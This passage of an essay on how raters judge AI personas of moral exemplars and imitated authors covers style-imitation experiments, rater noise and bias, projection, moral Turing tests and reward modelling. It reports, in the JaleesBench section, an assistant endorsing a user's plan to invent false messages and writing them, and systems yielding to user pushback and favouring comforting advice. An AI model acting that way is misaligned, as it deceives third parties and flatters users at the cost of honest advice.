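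For each author, three of the trained writers each wrote a passage of up to 450 words for $75. They had 20 excerpts from the author's books, a description of the author's style and a summary of a real passage whose content they had to reproduce. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions. In a second condition, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, leaving out the passage it would have to imitate.

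Raters saw a human's and an AI's imitation of an author side by side, without being told which was which. Some raters chose the better-written passage. Others also saw a real passage by the author and chose the imitation closer to the author's style.

The AI was therefore compared only with other imitators, never with the original writers. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, a companion paper on the same experiment, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) explain that the real passages were left out because judges might have recognised them or found them online. The results show which of two imitations readers find closer to Atwood, but they can't show that anyone prefers an imitation to her own writing.

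The researchers report their results as odds ratios. The odds of winning are the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing. If the AI passage wins 74% of the time, its odds are 74 to 26, or about 2.85, and the human passage's odds are 26 to 74, or about 0.35. The odds ratio is the AI passage's odds divided by the human passage's odds, which is about 8. An odds ratio of 8 therefore means that the AI passage wins just under three times for every loss, not eight times. A ratio of 1 means neither passage has an advantage, and a ratio below 1 means the human passage wins more often.

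The table gives the odds ratio for each group, followed by the share of comparisons that the AI passage won.

| Judgment | AI method | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | Prompting | 0.16 (29%) | 1.06 (51%) |
| Style | Fine-tuning | 8.16 (74%) | 16.65 (80%) |
| Quality | Prompting | 0.13 (27%) | 1.82 (57%) |
| Quality | Fine-tuning | 1.87 (58%) | 5.42 (70%) |

When the models worked from a prompt, the trained writers clearly judged the human imitations closer in style to the real passage. The general readers, who saw the same passage, split almost evenly. In the caricature experiment by Rhodes and colleagues, strangers who had a photograph for reference preferred the accurate drawing, but comparing two pieces of prose with a third is evidently harder than comparing faces.

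A persona rater could have either kind of expertise without the other. A historian might know everything Gandhi did in 1920 but be a poor judge of prose style, and a novelist who judges style very well might never have read Gandhi.

When explaining their choices, general readers mostly praised passages that flowed well or were easy to follow. Trained writers more often quoted particular lines and discussed the narrator's perspective, the imagery or the syntax. One general reader complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were "unbearably long". That is a fair objection to the quality of the writing, but it would be backwards as a judgment of fidelity, because Wallace is famous for very long sentences. Such a judgment would come from a taste for polish, since a reader who was matching a stereotype of Wallace would have welcomed the long sentences.

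The trained writers could also favor readable prose. After learning that AI had generated some of the passages they had preferred, one said they had been "looking primarily for just readability" and might have chosen the easier passage over the more unusual one.

Both groups preferred the AI's style once the models were fine-tuned. One explanation is that the trained writers had been detecting AI all along. An automatic detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The more likely the detector rated a prompted passage to be AI-written, the less the trained writers liked it, and clichés accounted for part of this. On this explanation, they objected less after fine-tuning because the clichés were gone. But the fine-tuned models had also processed every book by the author, while the human imitators had 20 excerpts. The models may have become the better imitators,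 in which case both groups were right. It isn't possible to tell from the preferences alone which explanation is correct.

### Noise and bias

Trained writers also agreed with one another about the style of the prompted passages more than general readers did. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, on which 0 again means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.58 among trained writers and 0.10 among general readers. If both options are equally popular, two raters will agree half the time by chance, so a kappa of 0.58 means they agree 79% of the time and a kappa of 0.10 means 55%.

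Low agreement suggests noise, which is error that differs from one rater to the next. Bias is error that raters have in common. A simple model of a rating adds the two to the quality the researcher wants to measure:

rating = fidelity + shared bias + individual noise

If the noise in each rating is independent, averaging ratings from *n* raters divides the typical size of the noise by the square root of *n* but leaves the bias they share unchanged. With a hundred raters, the noise is a tenth as large as with one.

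Researchers who respond to unreliable ratings by collecting more of them can make their results worse. Adding raters reduces random error, but it also makes the majority more likely to reflect a bias that the raters share. Suppose that each rater independently picks the less faithful of two answers 57% of the time, which is only a little worse than a coin toss. A majority of 21 raters will pick the wrong answer about 74% of the time, a majority of 101 about 92% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 almost always. If each rater were instead right 57% of the time, a majority of 1,001 would almost always be right.

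Chakrabarty and colleagues' general readers seem to have shown both noise and bias. Their judgments of style in the prompted condition look mostly like noise, since agreement was low and the split was nearly even. Their judgments of quality were just as scattered, with a kappa of 0.08, but leaned towards the AI. Such a lean is obvious across several hundred readers even though it can't be seen in any one of them. It counts as bias only if the trained writers' standard is the right one, which is debatable for the quality of prose.

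An older experiment lets us work out how much of a disagreement is due to noise. In *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique* (Kaufman, Baer and colleagues, 2008), 205 students wrote very short science-fiction poems modelled on haiku. Ten published poets and 106 other students then independently rated the poems for creativity. The two groups' average ratings correlated at only 0.22.

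Individual students agreed with one another very little, but the average of all 106 was highly reliable, at 0.94 on a scale where 1 means no noise. Noise is therefore probably not the reason the students' average differed from the poets' ratings. A standard formula gives the expected reliability of the average for a smaller or larger group, and how well that average should match the poets.

| Students averaged | Reliability of their average | Expected correlation with the poets |
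|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| 106 | 0.94 | 0.22 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.22 |

Even an unlimited number of students would hardly agree more closely with the poets than these 106 did. Kaufman and colleagues conclude that the students shared a standard that differed from the poets'.

Averaging students' ratings worked much better for short stories. *Furious Activity vs. Understanding* (Kaufman, Baer and colleagues, 2013) compared the ratings of random groups of ten students, drawn from a pool of 106, with those of ten professional writers. The correlation averaged 0.56 for the groups of ten and rose to 0.72 for all 106 students together. The students' shared standard was largely the same as the experts', so averaging out the noise in individual ratings brought the students closer to the experts.

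For both poems and stories, individual students agreed poorly with one another, but the full group's average was very reliable. A researcher could not have told from the students' ratings alone that their average was a fair substitute for expert ratings in only one of the two cases. Persona evaluations have the same problem when they cite agreement among their annotators as evidence of quality.

Raters may not need to know much to do better than the students did. In the story experiment, English teachers' ratings correlated at 0.86 with those of the professional writers, and trainee elementary school teachers' ratings correlated at 0.80. The 2013 paper also reviews an experiment in which gifted young writers' ratings of poems correlated at 0.78 with experts' ratings. Similarly, in the Dennett experiment, readers of a philosophy blog did about as well as the specialists.

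How much knowledge a rater needs also depends on the question. Kaufman and colleagues asked 15 professional engineers, 31 first-year engineering students and 274 psychology students to rate five mousetraps. On overall creativity, the psychology students' average ratings correlated at only 0.29 with the engineers', and the engineering students' at 0.52. On whether the trap would work, the correlation was almost 0.8 for both groups of students. Correlations across five mousetraps are very rough, but the pattern makes sense. Most people can judge whether a trap will catch a mouse, just as most people can tell that Gandhi wouldn't cheer on a mob. Judging whether a design is elegant, or whether an answer weighs duties as Gandhi did, takes more training.

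In research on creativity, expert opinion usually defines the right answer. A persona can also be checked against a record of what the person said, which can reveal a bias the experts share. Eleven of the 25 Dennett experts preferred the same answer about robots, one Dennett hadn't given, and only five chose his own. If a hundred more experts had voted the same way, the mistake would have looked like a firm consensus.

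### Members and pretenders

People can also become experts by living as part of a group. Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, developed an experiment called the Imitation Game to test this kind of expertise. A judge who belongs to a group types questions to two hidden people, one a member of the group and the other a pretender. The judge reads their answers, then says who is pretending and with how much confidence.

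In one version, blind people pretended to be sighted and sighted people pretended to be blind. Sighted judges struggled to identify the blind pretenders, but blind judges usually caught the sighted ones. Collins and Evans argue that this is because blind people grow up constantly hearing sighted people talk about seeing, while few sighted people spend much time talking with blind people.

Interactional expertise is fluency in a group's way of talking without the ability to do what its members do. Collins had spent decades among physicists who study gravitational waves, and in 2006 he tested himself. He and a physicist answered the same technical questions, and nine specialists compared their answers. Seven couldn't tell who was the physicist, and two chose Collins. An outsider can therefore learn enough to pass as a member, which suggests that an outsider can also learn enough to judge. The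 specialists' failure also shows that even members can't always spot a well-prepared imitator.

Language models are trained on a vast amount of conversation, but they can still fail to pass as members of a social group. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, found that models given a social identity often answered more like people imitating that group than like its members. They recruited 3,200 Americans, covering 16 identities defined by race, gender, age or disability. Some answered questions as themselves, and others as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers then asked four models from 2023, including GPT-4, to answer as members of each group, and compared the results with both sets of human answers.

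The study used six measures of similarity on each of the four models, giving 24 comparisons per question. When the question was what it is like to belong to the group, the models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 of 24 comparisons for white people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. The tendency was weaker on questions about opinions, such as views on immigration, and affected a somewhat different set of groups. It disappeared in tasks such as judging whether a message was offensive, where identity made little difference to the answers.

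When GPT-4 was asked to discuss immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned not being able to see the crowds at the border. A sighted person pretending to be blind in the Imitation Game might make the same mistake of treating a blind person's opinions as opinions about blindness. Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the training text. People rarely state their identity when they write about immigration, so text that mentions blindness is often written about blind people by people who aren't blind. When the researchers replaced racial labels with names that suggested the same identity, the models' answers moved closer to those of real members of the group.

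Wang and colleagues measured how similar the answers were but didn't ask anyone to rate them. Sighted raters would plausibly find GPT-4's answer more convincing than blind raters would, because it resembles what sighted people write when they imitate blind people. If so, a panel without members of the group would reward the model for writing like an outsider. The study tested early models, and newer ones may write less like outsiders.

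In *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked people with close knowledge of Down syndrome to assess a persona. Their system generates characters with the condition for product designers to talk to and bases the replies on published accounts of real lives. Ten people, including relatives, teachers and speech therapists, each created three personas and chatted with one of them.

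Most of these raters found the facts largely accurate. The personas mentioned visual schedules and checklists, which the specialists recognised from their own work, and one rater thought the enthusiasm for Taylor Swift was about right. But the manner was wrong, because the replies were long, tidy and relentlessly cheerful. One rater put the level of speech "at least three standard deviations" above what was realistic. Several objected to the constant happiness because it matched the popular belief that people with Down syndrome are always happy.

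Raters who knew how people with Down syndrome talk treated fluent paragraphs as an error, whereas an ordinary panel might have taken them for good writing. The stereotype was mainly in the tone, so someone checking facts would have missed it. For example, one piece of advice was correct, but a rater said a person with Down syndrome "would never say this".

The raters didn't always agree about what counted as a stereotype. When the system offered waiter as an occupation, one rater objected that only a very high-functioning person could do that job, an objection that someone else might call a stereotype. None of the ten raters had Down syndrome, so the experiment shows only what people close to the group noticed. Its members might have noticed other things, and Wu and colleagues recommend involving them directly.

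### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

Experts on an exemplar often say that an answer just sounds right or wrong. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein discussed when to trust such impressions in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Kahneman had long studied errors of judgment, and Klein had studied firefighters who made good decisions in seconds, so they were surprised to find that they largely agreed. They concluded that skilled intuition is a form of recognition and depends on two conditions. The situation must contain regular cues to what is true or what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn them.

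Nurses in neonatal wards meet both conditions, and can sometimes tell that a premature baby has an infection before tests detect it. Stock pickers do not, because share prices offer few dependable cues. Kahneman and Klein also warned that confidence does not prove skill, since people feel confident whenever their own explanation seems coherent to them.

The Dennett experts had plenty of cues but probably little practice at guessing whether he wrote a paragraph and then finding out, since even thirty years of reading a philosopher involves almost none. But feedback doesn't guarantee improvement. It didn't help the people who judged self-descriptions for Jakesch and colleagues, perhaps because the useful cues were too weak to learn in a short session.

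When the exemplar is dead, the conditions hold to different degrees for wording, positions and reasoning. They hold best for wording, because a writer's habits are fairly regular and a scholar can sometimes check a guess. For example, the editors of Gandhi's collected works had to decide which unsigned articles in his newspaper *Indian Opinion* were his, and they could consult two men who had worked with him in South Africa.

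Gandhi's stated positions are less regular because he changed his mind, but people can get good feedback on their guesses about them. For example, someone who guesses what he thought in 1918 about recruiting soldiers can check the answer the same day.

Scholars get no feedback on their judgments of how Gandhi would have answered questions he never faced, such as those about gene editing. They can learn only whether their colleagues approve, and the colleagues may have the same picture of him. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about a doctor who was proud of predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues and infected them himself because he didn't wash his hands. Scholars could confirm their own intuitions in a similar way if they taught their students a shared reading of Gandhi and then took the students' agreement as evidence for it.

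A scholar can still give better reasons than a novice for rating a Gandhi persona's answer on gene editing, such as a passage on the limits of medicine, a case where Gandhi put a vow ahead of his family's health, or the date when he changed his mind. Other readers can check these reasons against the hundred volumes of his collected works, but they can't check a feeling that the answer sounds like him, however long the rater has spent reading Gandhi.

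## Why moral answers are rated on how they sound

A rater who has never read Gandhi can still score a Gandhi persona by their own ideas of what good people are like. Those ideas differ for different kinds of good people. In 2004 the psychologists Lawrence Walker and Karl Hennig studied the traits that people associate with a very just person, a very brave one and a very caring one. People pictured the caring person as warm and nurturing, the brave one as bold and forceful, and the just one as above all fair and principled.

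There may therefore be no single stereotype of a moral exemplar. A rater who thinks of Gandhi mainly as caring will expect him to encourage people, while one who thinks of him as brave may expect him to challenge them, and would be less surprised to read that he preferred fighting to running away. Still, the sayings commonly attributed to him, such as "be the change", mostly fit the image of a gentle sage.

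### Exemplars who made trouble

Real moral exemplars are often less gentle than the stereotype. In 2012 Jeremy Frimer, Walker and colleagues asked scholars to rate the morality of figures from *Time* magazine's lists of influential people. They then analysed speeches and interviews by the figures rated highest and by a comparison group rated lower. Both groups talked about power and achievement, but the exemplars mostly described them as ways of helping other people, while the comparison group tended to want them for their own sake. A rater who expects a saint to have no interest in power would mark down an interest that real exemplars often express.

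In 1963, Martin Luther King Jr. wrote from Birmingham jail to white clergymen who had urged him to be patient. He told them he had almost concluded that white moderates were a greater obstacle to Black freedom than the Ku Klux Klan, and that his protests were meant to create tension. In a 1966 Gallup poll, 63% of Americans viewed him unfavourably. The Quaker John Woolman refused to write wills that passed on enslaved people as property. When he stayed with slaveholders, he embarrassed them by insisting on paying the people who had served him. Mother Teresa, famous for her cheerfulness, wrote private letters describing decades in which she felt God was absent.

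A King persona that only rebuked people would be as distorted as a Jesus persona built only from his strangest sayings. But many of King's contemporaries disliked what he said because they understood it. People today can admire him without having to answer his demands, and their idea of how he sounded may leave those demands out.

### Projection

Raters may also attribute their own opinions to an exemplar. In 2009 the psychologist Nicholas Epley and colleagues published seven studies of how religious believers estimate God's views on questions such as abortion and the death penalty. Believers' own views were closer to their estimates of God's views than to their estimates of other people's views.

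That match could also arise if believers take their opinions from what they think God wants, so Epley's team tested for projection by trying to change people's opinions. In one experiment, participants read arguments about affirmative action, and in another, they gave a speech for or against their own position on the death penalty. When participants' views shifted, their estimates of God's views shifted in the same direction, while their estimates of the average American's views moved much less or not at all. The arguments about affirmative action gave participants no new information about God, so they were probably using their own opinions as a guide.

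Jesus is a closer comparison with Gandhi, since there is a written record of his teaching. In 2012 Lee Ross, Yphtach Lelkes and Alexandra Russell asked American Christians what Jesus would think about current political questions. The views that liberals and conservatives attributed to him differed almost as much as their own views did.

However, neither group simply attributed its own opinions to Jesus. Conservatives accepted that he would be more liberal than they were on taxing the rich to reduce inequality and on the treatment of immigrants. Liberals accepted that he would be more conservative than they were on abortion and same-sex marriage. The Gospels contain many passages about the poor and strangers, so conservatives may have been deferring to the text on those subjects. The Gospels don't mention abortion, so liberals may have been deferring to church teaching or to a popular image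 of a religious leader.

Raters who share a stereotype of Gandhi will agree about an answer whatever they think of it themselves, while raters who project their own opinions onto him will disagree when those opinions differ. The table shows invented scores that pacifists and people who accept self-defence might give to two possible answers from a Gandhi persona about the mob.

| Answer | Reason for the score | Pacifists | People who accept self-defence |
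|---|---|---|---|
| "Violence is never the answer" | Stereotype | 5 | 5 |
| "Violence is never the answer" | Projection | 5 | 2 |
| "Use as much force as the danger calls for" | Stereotype | 2 | 2 |
| "Use as much force as the danger calls for" | Projection | 2 | 5 |

Average ratings can hide whether raters are projecting their own views onto Gandhi or sharing a stereotype of him. If every rater projects and 70% of the panel are pacifists, the answer against violence averages 4.1 and the answer in favour of force averages 2.9. A researcher who saw only these averages might conclude that the panel shared a stereotype of Gandhi as a pacifist. If only half the panel were pacifists, both answers would average 3.5 and the ratings would look like noise.

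To tell the two apart, a researcher needs to know the raters' own views on force, ideally from questions they answered before they saw the persona. A correlation between their views and their scores would suggest projection, but some raters may have become pacifists because of Gandhi, which would produce the same correlation. Epley's method avoids that problem by changing the raters' views. If an essay on self-defence changes both a rater's own opinion and how much the persona "sounds like Gandhi" to that rater, the rater was projecting.

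Raters probably project their own views onto a person most when there is no record of that person's views to correct them. For example, a rater who approves of gene editing and admires Gandhi can easily conclude that Gandhi would have approved of it too.

### Explanations that seemed more virtuous

People in the studies of God and Jesus had a particular figure in mind, but raters also judge the character of writers they know nothing about. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) measured this with moral explanations in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*. They recruited 299 American adults from an online panel and analyzed answers from 286 of them.

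The participants read ten pairs of short passages. Both passages in a pair explained why an action, such as robbing a passer-by at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, was or wasn't wrong. OpenAI's GPT-4 had written one passage and a student the other. The researchers had collected answers from 68 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course and kept the best ones, but they used GPT-4's first answer every time. They corrected the grammar of both and removed phrases such as "in my opinion". Participants didn't know a machine had written any of the passages, and only seven guessed.

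For each pair, participants chose which writer was more virtuous, more intelligent and so on, or said they had no preference. The table gives the number of pairs in which the average participant favoured GPT-4, minus the number in which they favoured the student.

| Judgment | GPT-4's lead over ten pairs |
|---|---|
| More intelligent | 3.0 |
| More rational | 2.4 |
| Participant agrees more | 2.1 |
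| More trustworthy | 1.5 |
| More virtuous | 1.2 |
| Fairer | 1.1 |
| Better person | 1.1 |
| More compassionate | 0.0 |

Aharoni and colleagues report a large effect for overall quality, with a correlation-type measure of 0.64. This measure reflects how consistently participants preferred GPT-4, but the preference was modest. For a participant who recorded no ties, a lead of 1.2 on virtue would mean choosing GPT-4 in about 5.6 out of ten pairs.

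GPT-4 had its biggest leads on intelligence and rationality, much smaller ones on moral character, and none on compassion. Ratings of these traits also tended to rise and fall together. One explanation is a halo effect, in which participants who thought a passage was clever also rated its writer as somewhat more moral. But agreement could have produced the same pattern, since participants agreed with GPT-4 more often and people may well think better of someone who shares their opinions.

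Both passages condemn the armed robbery. The student wrote that the robber had hurt an innocent man and taken a hard-working person's money to feed an addiction. GPT-4 wrote that the robber had violated the passer-by's "right to safety and personal autonomy" and that the crime would continue a cycle of addiction and harm. Since the verdicts were the same, a participant who found one writer more virtuous had to go by the reasons and their wording. GPT-4's passages were also about a quarter longer, averaging 405 characters against 324.

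When participants learned that each pair contained a machine's answer, 80% of them identified it more than half the time. Seven out of ten said the word choice differed, and the same share mentioned length. These explanations came after the fact, but they suggest the difference in style was easy to see.

A reply in the same journal, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), argues that style explains the result. Aharoni and colleagues had already acknowledged that style and content are hard to separate, because readers infer meaning from word choice, and had recommended repeating the experiment with passages of equal length. But style probably isn't the whole explanation. GPT-4's answer about the robbery contained an extra reason, and an answer with more reasons may deserve a higher rating.

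### When the verdict differs as well as the voice

A direct test of the style explanation would keep a model's reasons the same and change only its prose. *A moral Turing test*, published in August 2026 by Basile Garcia, Crystal Qian (Google DeepMind) and Stefano Palminteri, comes fairly close. Its design is useful, although the models were old ones from the GPT-3.5 family.

Thirty people and two models, davinci-002 and davinci-003, responded to 60 scenarios and explained their answers. Some scenarios had no moral stakes. Others were impersonal dilemmas, such as whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. The rest were personal dilemmas, which involve harming someone directly, such as by pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. New participants then read the responses, guessed whether a person or a machine had written each one, and said whether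 they agreed with the verdict and with the explanation.

Raters had no overall preference between people and the models. They agreed more with people in non-moral scenarios, more with the models in personal dilemmas, and about equally with both in impersonal dilemmas. The models' advantage in personal dilemmas was clear only for davinci-003.

The researchers suggest that people want careful reasoning when a decision is hard, but the preference may have had little to do with prose. Participants may simply have agreed with davinci-003's verdicts, and agreement with the verdict made up half of the agreement score. In personal dilemmas, davinci-003 approved of sacrificing someone less often than the human respondents did, so a participant who thinks it wrong to push a man off a bridge would agree with it more often, however it wrote. In these dilemmas, participants also tended to disagree with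 responses that used words such as "lives" and "save", which usually appear in arguments for the sacrifice.

The researchers also had a model rewrite davinci-002's explanations to make them shorter and add typing errors. When another 77 participants read these versions, the preference for the machine in personal dilemmas disappeared. The researchers took this as a sign that the quality of the language had mattered, but the original explanations had only a small, statistically uncertain advantage to begin with. The abstract lists length, typing errors and first-person pronouns among the features that influenced agreement, but the detailed analysis found almost no link between them and agreement. These features did clearly influence who participants thought the writer was.

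Participants also agreed less with responses they believed a machine had written, whether or not one had. This could be prejudice against AI, but disliking an argument may also lead people to believe a machine wrote it.

### A columnist and his imitator

The undergraduates in the experiment by Aharoni and colleagues weren't experts on ethics. Danica Dillion and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with someone who is, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' moral questions in The New York Times column "The Ethicist". According to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, 900 people recruited online rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. The Decoder reports that the ratings covered 50 dilemmas and didn't differ significantly on nuance, and that GPT-4o's advice contained more moral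 and positive language.

That difference in language fits the idea that people rate moral advice partly by its tone. A reply full of words like "compassion" and "integrity" looks more ethical at a glance than one about who signed a lease. But the correlation doesn't prove this, since advice in warm language may also be better in other ways.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist quoted by Scientific American, objected to the method because someone reading quickly might have trouble accepting an answer that Appiah had thought about for a long time. He saw no reason to trust the average of such reactions over Appiah's judgment. This is a fair criticism of any claim that GPT-4o is the better ethicist, but it applies less to a claim about what readers like, which is what the ratings measured.

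Christian Terwiesch and two colleagues at the Wharton School compared GPT-4 with Appiah in 2023. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) reports the results, along with a later experiment. The researchers gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as a sample of his style, so that differences in style would not decide the outcome. They used only dilemmas that the newspaper had published after GPT-4's release. They point out that some dilemmas in the GPT-4o comparison were published before that model's release, so GPT-4o may have seen some of Appiah's answers in training.

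Some raters scored single pieces of advice for usefulness on a seven-point scale. GPT-4 and Appiah scored about the same, 0.11 points apart. Other raters saw both pieces of advice without knowing who had written them, and chose one.

| Raters | How often they chose GPT-4's advice |
|---|---|
| Online panel | 59.6% |
| MBA students | 51.3% |
| Academics and clergy | 55.5% |
| All raters | 57% |

The experts' result is weak evidence that knowledge makes no difference, because only 11 experts made these choices and they were experts on ethics rather than on Appiah. Given the statistical uncertainty, experts in general might choose GPT-4 anywhere from a third to three-quarters of the time.

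GPT-4's lead in this experiment was smaller than GPT-4o's seems to have been. Matching the style may have removed part of GPT-4's advantage, as the style explanation predicts. But the two experiments used different models, dilemmas and questions, so the comparison is weak.

Terwiesch told Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, that Appiah attributed the result of the Wharton experiment to the AI's persuasiveness and to its having found a "cultural average" through its broad training. A cultural average would be advice that most readers already half believe. A philosopher who has thought about a dilemma for a week may reach a conclusion that fewer people share, and a panel would then mark down the part of the advice that took the most thought.

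An average of this kind would play down whatever is distinctive about Appiah, unlike the exaggerated stereotype that Bordalo and colleagues model. Readers who want useful advice may not mind. An average of many people's opinions can be more accurate than one expert's opinion if those people don't share a bias. So Appiah's explanation doesn't by itself imply that GPT-4's advice was worse than his.

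Terwiesch told Scientific American that the model had "learned to pretend to be Dr. Appiah". But the raters didn't have to say which advice was more like Appiah's, so the 57% doesn't measure how well the model imitated him. A developer building an Appiah persona could easily misread that figure as evidence of fidelity.

In their later experiment, Meincke and colleagues measured how much labeling advice as human or AI affected people's preferences. Of the people who read only the dilemmas, 72.6% said they would rather have advice from a human expert than from an AI. Among people who read both pieces of advice with correct labels, 53.2% preferred the human advice, compared with 46.3% of those who read them without labels. The researchers assigned people to these groups at random, so the labels account for this difference of about seven percentage points. Reading the advice seems to have mattered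 more, though the first group answered a somewhat different question. A label can still change how people judge moral advice, and a persona evaluation labels answers with the name of someone widely admired.

### A real text and doubtful advice

A religious assistant can sound trustworthy by quoting scripture. *JaleesBench* (Kadous and Olsen, 2026) tests whether AI assistants are good company for a Muslim user. It uses 140 dilemmas based on *Riyad al-Salihin*, a thirteenth-century collection of Quranic verses and sayings of the Prophet arranged by virtue. In each test, a user describes a situation, receives an answer and then pushes back, for example by insisting or by flattering the assistant. Scores run from −1 for harmful company to +1 for advice in the Prophet's manner.

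In one dilemma, a user wants to reconcile two brothers by falsely telling each that the other has spoken affectionately about him. Ansari, an assistant built for Muslims, found a genuine text that permits a well-meant untruth to make peace between people. It told the user that the plan was "not only permissible; it is highly praised" and wrote the invented messages. Ansari got the lowest score no matter how the user pushed back. It runs on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. When the researchers gave that model a one-page guide that warned against inventing quotations, it refused and offered truthful messages instead.

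A fact-checker would find that the text Ansari cited exists, but Kadous and Olsen think Ansari was wrong to apply it to this case. Someone who knows only how the tradition sounds could not notice this mistake, and might trust the advice more because of the citation. Ansari cited scripture in about 97% of its first answers to dilemmas with no religious content, while the general-purpose models did so in about 2%.

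The verdict on the two brothers is open to question, though. Classical Muslim scholars disagreed about whether the permission covers outright falsehood or only ambiguous wording. A more permissive scholar might defend at least part of Ansari's answer. No scholar had formally reviewed the dilemmas or the scores when Kadous and Olsen published them.

The judges were also language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the case doesn't show that human raters are misled by scriptural citations. The judges had the relevant texts, but agreed on the exact score only 66% of the time. Still, the case shows that an answer can quote a real source and give advice that a judge with the same sources rejects. A later stage of checking would have to cover whether a passage supports the answer as well as whether it is genuine.

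Model judges may also be biased toward moral characters. In the role-playing study by Jun and colleagues, GPT-4o gave all five models it scored higher marks for playing moral characters than immoral ones. In interviews, the gap was 0.20 to 0.35 points on a five-point scale. In scenes with several characters, it was about 6 to 9 points on a scale where averages ranged from 19 to 45.

Jun and colleagues also rewrote characters' profiles to reverse their morality. Turning good characters bad lowered one model's score by 22 points in the scenes with several characters, while turning bad ones good raised it by only about 3. Changing only a character's motives had roughly half the effect of the full change. The gap therefore depends on the moral content rather than the particular characters.

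The reason remains unclear. Jun and colleagues point to the effects of training, and also note that villains' profiles contain more conflict and manipulation, which may be harder to act out. They doubt that the judge simply favors kind characters, because GPT-4o's scores rose when they strengthened the villainous traits in the answers. This is good evidence that the judge took the profiles into account, but it doesn't rule out a smaller bias toward kind characters.

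### Whether the ideal would be a better target

Someone who wants a model to behave well could object that fidelity is the wrong goal. Gandhi wrote with contempt about Black Africans during his early years in South Africa, and a faithful persona of the young Gandhi would do the same. Most people who consult a moral exemplar want help acting well, and the Gandhi of popular imagination, who is patient and kind to everyone, may help them more than the historical man would.

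Some support for this view comes from Immanuel Kant, who argued in 1785 that we must compare even Jesus with our own ideal of moral perfection before we can recognise him as perfect. If so, the ideal comes first and the historical person only illustrates it. Religious communities have long put the ideal first in a similar way by retelling the lives of saints without the quarrels and failures, and people have learned from those stories.

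Non-expert raters' opinions also deserve more weight on what makes good advice than on what Gandhi believed. Someone who hasn't read his collected works can't say whether he would have written a particular sentence, but they have kept and broken promises and cared for relatives, so their opinion about good advice counts for something. If raters are choosing the better adviser, preferring an idealized Gandhi to the one in the historical record may not be an error.

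The raters' ideal may leave out what made the exemplar admirable. Woolman's hosts would probably have rated him more courteous if he had silently accepted their hospitality, but his example mattered to later opponents of slavery because he refused to do so. People who build an ideal from what they like to hear would tend to leave out unwelcome demands first, because meeting those demands means giving something up.

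There is experimental evidence that people resent such demands on themselves. In 2008 the psychologist Benoît Monin and colleagues had participants make a speech against their own beliefs, then told them about someone who had refused on principle. The participants disliked the person who had refused, but observers who had not made a speech preferred that person to someone who had complied.

Persona raters, like the observers, do not face the dilemma themselves, so they can admire an answer that tells someone else to stand unarmed in front of a mob attacking a neighbour's house. A panel may therefore rate a demanding persona more highly than users who bring it their own problems would. If a developer then collected ratings from those users, the scores could favour a more comforting adviser than the panel did.

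JaleesBench provides some evidence that models already lean towards comforting users. The eight systems did best on dilemmas about patience and repentance, where good advice is also encouraging, and worse on justice and contentment, where good advice has to oppose what the user wants. Kadous and Olsen write that the general-purpose systems "console readily and constrain reluctantly". The differences between virtues were small on average, and the scores came from model judges. Pressure from users had a larger effect. When users insisted or made a personal appeal, Ansari's score fell by about 0.6 on a scale two points wide, and every system gave worse advice on average after users pushed back.

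But an unwelcome demand can still be wrong. In November 1938 Gandhi advised the Jews of Germany to resist the Nazis non-violently and to accept the suffering that followed. The philosopher Martin Buber, who had left Germany that year, replied in an open letter that Gandhi had misunderstood what German Jews faced. A Gandhi persona that repeated the advice would be faithful to one of his hardest principles, and most people today would think the advice disastrous.

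Both sides are therefore partly right, because they are answering different questions. Raters can judge whether Gandhi would have said something from the historical record, but to judge whether it is good advice they have to consider the reasons for it and what would happen to someone who followed it. His 1938 advice would deserve a 5 on the first question and could deserve a 1 on the second. When raters score only how much an answer sounds like a wise and good man, they combine the two questions and give the highest marks to answers that sound acceptable on both.

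A developer who prefers the ideal can call the persona a moral adviser and leave Gandhi's name off it, so that users have no reason to think he held its opinions. Before anyone rates the answers, the developer would still have to list the unwelcome things the adviser should be willing to say. Otherwise an adviser that never says them could win every comparison, since raters who see two comforting answers have no reason to notice what is missing.

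## How rater bias enters preference data and training

Raters' comparisons are used to rank models, but developers also train models on them, so a preference that raters share, such as one for comforting advisers, can become a tendency of the model. First, a program learns to predict which answers raters choose, and then the language model learns to write answers that the program scores highly.

### From choices to a reward

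Developers usually collect preference data as pairwise choices. They use the choices to build a reward model, a program that reads a question and an answer and gives the answer a number, the reward. Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the difference between two rewards into a probability:

probability that raters choose A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

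If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. If raters choose the gentler of two Gandhi answers 57% of the time, the formula makes that answer's reward 0.28 higher, whether raters thought it truer to Gandhi, better written or more pleasant. Once the reward model has learned from enough choices, it can score any number of answers that no rater has seen.

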